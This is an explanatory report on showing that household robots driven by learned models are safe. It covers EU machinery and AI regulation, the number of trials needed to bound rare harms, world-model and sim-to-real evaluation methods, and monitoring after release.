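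Where the Regulation does apply, it gives people much stronger protection than property. Its first article mentions domestic animals and property "where appropriate", but the annex of detailed requirements defines a hazard only as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a robot that ruins a laptop has not created a hazard in that sense. The Regulation covers semantic safety through its rules on misuse, which require makers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Where applicable, autonomous machines must also give their operators a comprehensible account of what they are going to do and why.

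The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery. Two of them concern machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. A learned system that detects people and stops the arm would qualify if it keeps changing. It is less clear whether a model that the maker trains once and then freezes would qualify, or whether refusing to put a cloth on a burner is a safety function. The regulation's definition of a safety function covers any function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk, so a check on the robot's plans probably fits, but a VLM's general judgement may not.

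Perlo and colleagues complained that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, overlapped in "confusing and tangled" ways. The EU has since changed this with its Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace safety standards, says this amendment came late and was contentious for a long time.

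A further EU legal act is due to move the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation. That act must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation may apply without these requirements for up to 18 months. In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act, once those exist. The change removes duplicate paperwork, but nobody yet knows how strict the new requirements will be.

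### Thirty thousand clean trials

None of these rules states how many tests are enough. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a maker needs about 30,000 trials without serious harm, according to the rule of three. If one trial does cause serious harm, the maker needs about 47,000 trials in total.

At two minutes per trial, 30,000 trials take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks for one robot working day and night. That is feasible for one kind of task, but fifty kinds would take 50,000 hours, not far below the 65,000 hours that all of Agility's robots combined have worked for customers.

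The maker could save time by drawing 30,000 tasks at random from all household requests. This would fairly test the robot's average performance, but a kind of task that makes up 1 in 1,000 requests would appear only about 30 times. If the robot completed all 30 without a failure, the maker could conclude only that it fails at that task less than about 10% of the time.

One in 10,000 is also a lenient target. At that rate, a household that gives 10,000 instructions a year would suffer one serious harm a year on average. Reducing that to one every 1,000 years would require a rate of 1 in 10 million, and showing that a robot meets it would take 30 million trials without a serious harm.

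When the maker updates the model, the strict view, as with self-driving cars, is that the count of test hours starts again. Repeating 50,000 hours of tests every month would occupy about 70 robots around the clock. If the maker keeps the scanner and its stop circuit independent of the model, an update leaves the evidence for the body claim mostly intact. The semantic claim has the least evidence to begin with, and it loses the most with each update because it depends almost entirely on the model.

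The Machinery Regulation only partly addresses this problem. A change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it and it requires new guards or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planned update that made a model worse at detecting medicine bottles would probably not qualify. The original risk assessment must still cover foreseeable hazards from behaviour that the manufacturer intends to evolve.

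### Testing in a generated video

Simulated trials are much cheaper than physical ones, but building a physics simulator takes a lot of work, and liquids, cloth and people are hard to model. A video world model instead generates video of what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind trained its Veo 2 video model further on robot recordings. The model starts from a real image of the scene and generates matching views for four cameras. The robot's VLA responds to these images as if they were real, and the model then generates the views that would follow from its movements, which makes the test closed-loop.

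The team compared eight versions of a VLA on five tasks with a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. This comparison and the tests in altered scenes took more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most: an unfamiliar object to pick up, followed by a new background, then extra objects on the table.

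It also helped find hazards. The team used an image editor to add dangers to pictures of the scene and kept only cases in which neither the picture nor the instruction alone revealed the problem. The simulated robot touched a human hand beside a red block when told to grab the block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team rebuilt the scenes with props.

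This kind of test suits the second step of a safety case, finding hazards, better than the fifth. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, which is too short for a blanket to catch fire or for a robot to finish many errands. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was working, and the videos did not reliably simulate contact with small objects. If an object appeared from nowhere in 1 of 1,000 videos, the error would hardly affect a ranking of eight VLAs, but it would invalidate a claim about a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

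Newer world models predict success rates more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six robot models in the same 90 sessions each. For each session, a world model generated the remaining images from the first image and the robot's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged whether the task had succeeded. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983 across the six models. However, the actions seem to come from recordings of the real sessions, so the robot models couldn't react to the generated images. The result also covers only ordinary success, which happens often enough to measure in 90 sessions.

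### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A maker can also accept that the simulator is biased and measure the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run many scenes in simulation and repeat a random few on the real robot. Their estimate of the robot's real performance is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the repeated scenes.

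Suppose the robot scores 70% on average in simulation, and the real robot scores 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one in the repeated scenes. The estimate is then 75%. The method also gives a confidence interval that remains valid with small samples. The interval narrows only if the simulator's errors vary less from scene to scene than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm that picked up and placed about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90% interval for one model shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that reaching the same width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more trials. For another model, π0, the saving was over 20%. When they left out one difficult starting position, simulated and real scores no longer correlated,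 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

For rare harm, even a 25% saving would only reduce 30,000 real trials to 22,500, and the saving will probably be smaller. The real harm rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the rate at which the real robot does harm in scenes where the simulation showed none. To show that this second rate is below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 paired trials in which the robot does no harm that the simulation missed. The simulator therefore doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed unless the maker assumes something about the simulator's errors.

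Matching each real trial with a simulated twin is also laborious. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid it by treating the test as a series of bets. To test whether the harm rate could be *p*, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each trial multiplies that money by

1 + *b*(*y* − *p*),

where *y* is 1 if the robot does harm and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is a stake that the gambler chooses beforehand. If *p* is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A gambler who does reach 20 can therefore rule out *p* with 95% confidence. The simulators only advise on the stakes. A bad simulator wastes money but can't make the conclusion invalid, and the tester may stop at any time.

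In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials. These gains are larger than those Badithela and colleagues report, although the two papers used different tests and comparisons.

A clean record leaves much less room for improvement. If no trial does harm, the best that the gambler can do is to bet as heavily as the rules allow against harm, with *b* close to −1/(1 − *p*). Each clean trial then multiplies the money by almost 1/(1 − *p*), and it reaches 20 units once

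(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This is the condition behind the rule of three. Even if its simulators predict perfectly, the method needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Proving a low failure rate

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose combining such statistics with mathematical proof. Proving that a robot is safe in every possible scene is hopeless for complex AI models, they argue, so makers should prove that the average failure rate stays below a threshold *θ*. If *f*(*s*) is 1 when the robot fails in scene *s* and 0 when it doesn't, the goal is

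E[*f*(*s*)] < *θ*,

where E is the average over the scenes the robot will meet. As an example of such a threshold, they cite one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. The maker could start with a higher *θ* and lower it as the robot improves.

A measured failure rate is not enough, because the measurement can be wrong in three ways. The robot may behave differently in the test than in use, the sample may be too small, and the test scenes may not match real homes. He and colleagues therefore require

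measured rate + behaviour error + sampling error + scene error < *θ*.

More simulation reduces only the sampling error. The scene error looks like the hardest for household robots. Suppose the threshold *θ* is 1 in 10,000 and 1% of real tasks involve something absent from the test scenes, such as an oxygen cylinder beside a bed. If the maker knows nothing about how the robot behaves in those tasks, the bound has to allow for failure in all of them. The scene error could then be 1 in 100, which is 100 times the threshold.

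He and colleagues propose using formal methods to prove the robot safe in one group of scenes, and testing only the rest. This could greatly reduce the amount of testing. If proofs covered the 9,900 harmless tasks in a household's year, only the 100 dangerous ones would need testing. The robot would be allowed to fail in at most 1% of those, and 300 trials without a failure would show that it meets this limit. But somebody first has to sort the tasks, and robots are bad at judging whether a task is harmless. A dangerous task misjudged as harmless would go untested.

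The paper is a proposal and doesn't prove a failure rate for any robot. It lists the limits of formal methods and the rarity of failures among the unsolved problems. It is most useful as a checklist, because a maker who reports a failure rate without including the three errors has left out the parts most likely to be large.

### Evidence after release

A robot fleet produces real trials much faster than a laboratory. At 27 tasks a day each, 1,000 household robots would complete 27,000 tasks a day and pass 30,000 on the second day. But if the true rate of serious harm were 1 in 10,000 tasks, they would also hurt somebody or start a fire two or three times a day.

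A cautious maker would therefore start with supervised robots in a few homes. Ten robots need about 16 weeks to complete 30,000 tasks, and a supervisor can stop many of the dangerous ones. Supervised tasks don't show directly what the robot would have done alone, so the maker has to count each intervention that may have prevented harm as a failure. For the stricter target of 1 in 10 million, even 1,000 robots would need three years with no serious harm and no model update that resets the count.

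Near misses provide information sooner. Examples are the plan check blocking a dangerous step, or an owner moving a bottle that the robot has put in the wrong place. Near misses don't give an injury rate directly, but a sudden rise after an update would be a good reason to withdraw the update. Owners would have to report many of them, because the robot may not notice them. The Machinery Regulation already lists serious "close calls" among the information the European Commission considers when deciding which machines need stricter assessment.
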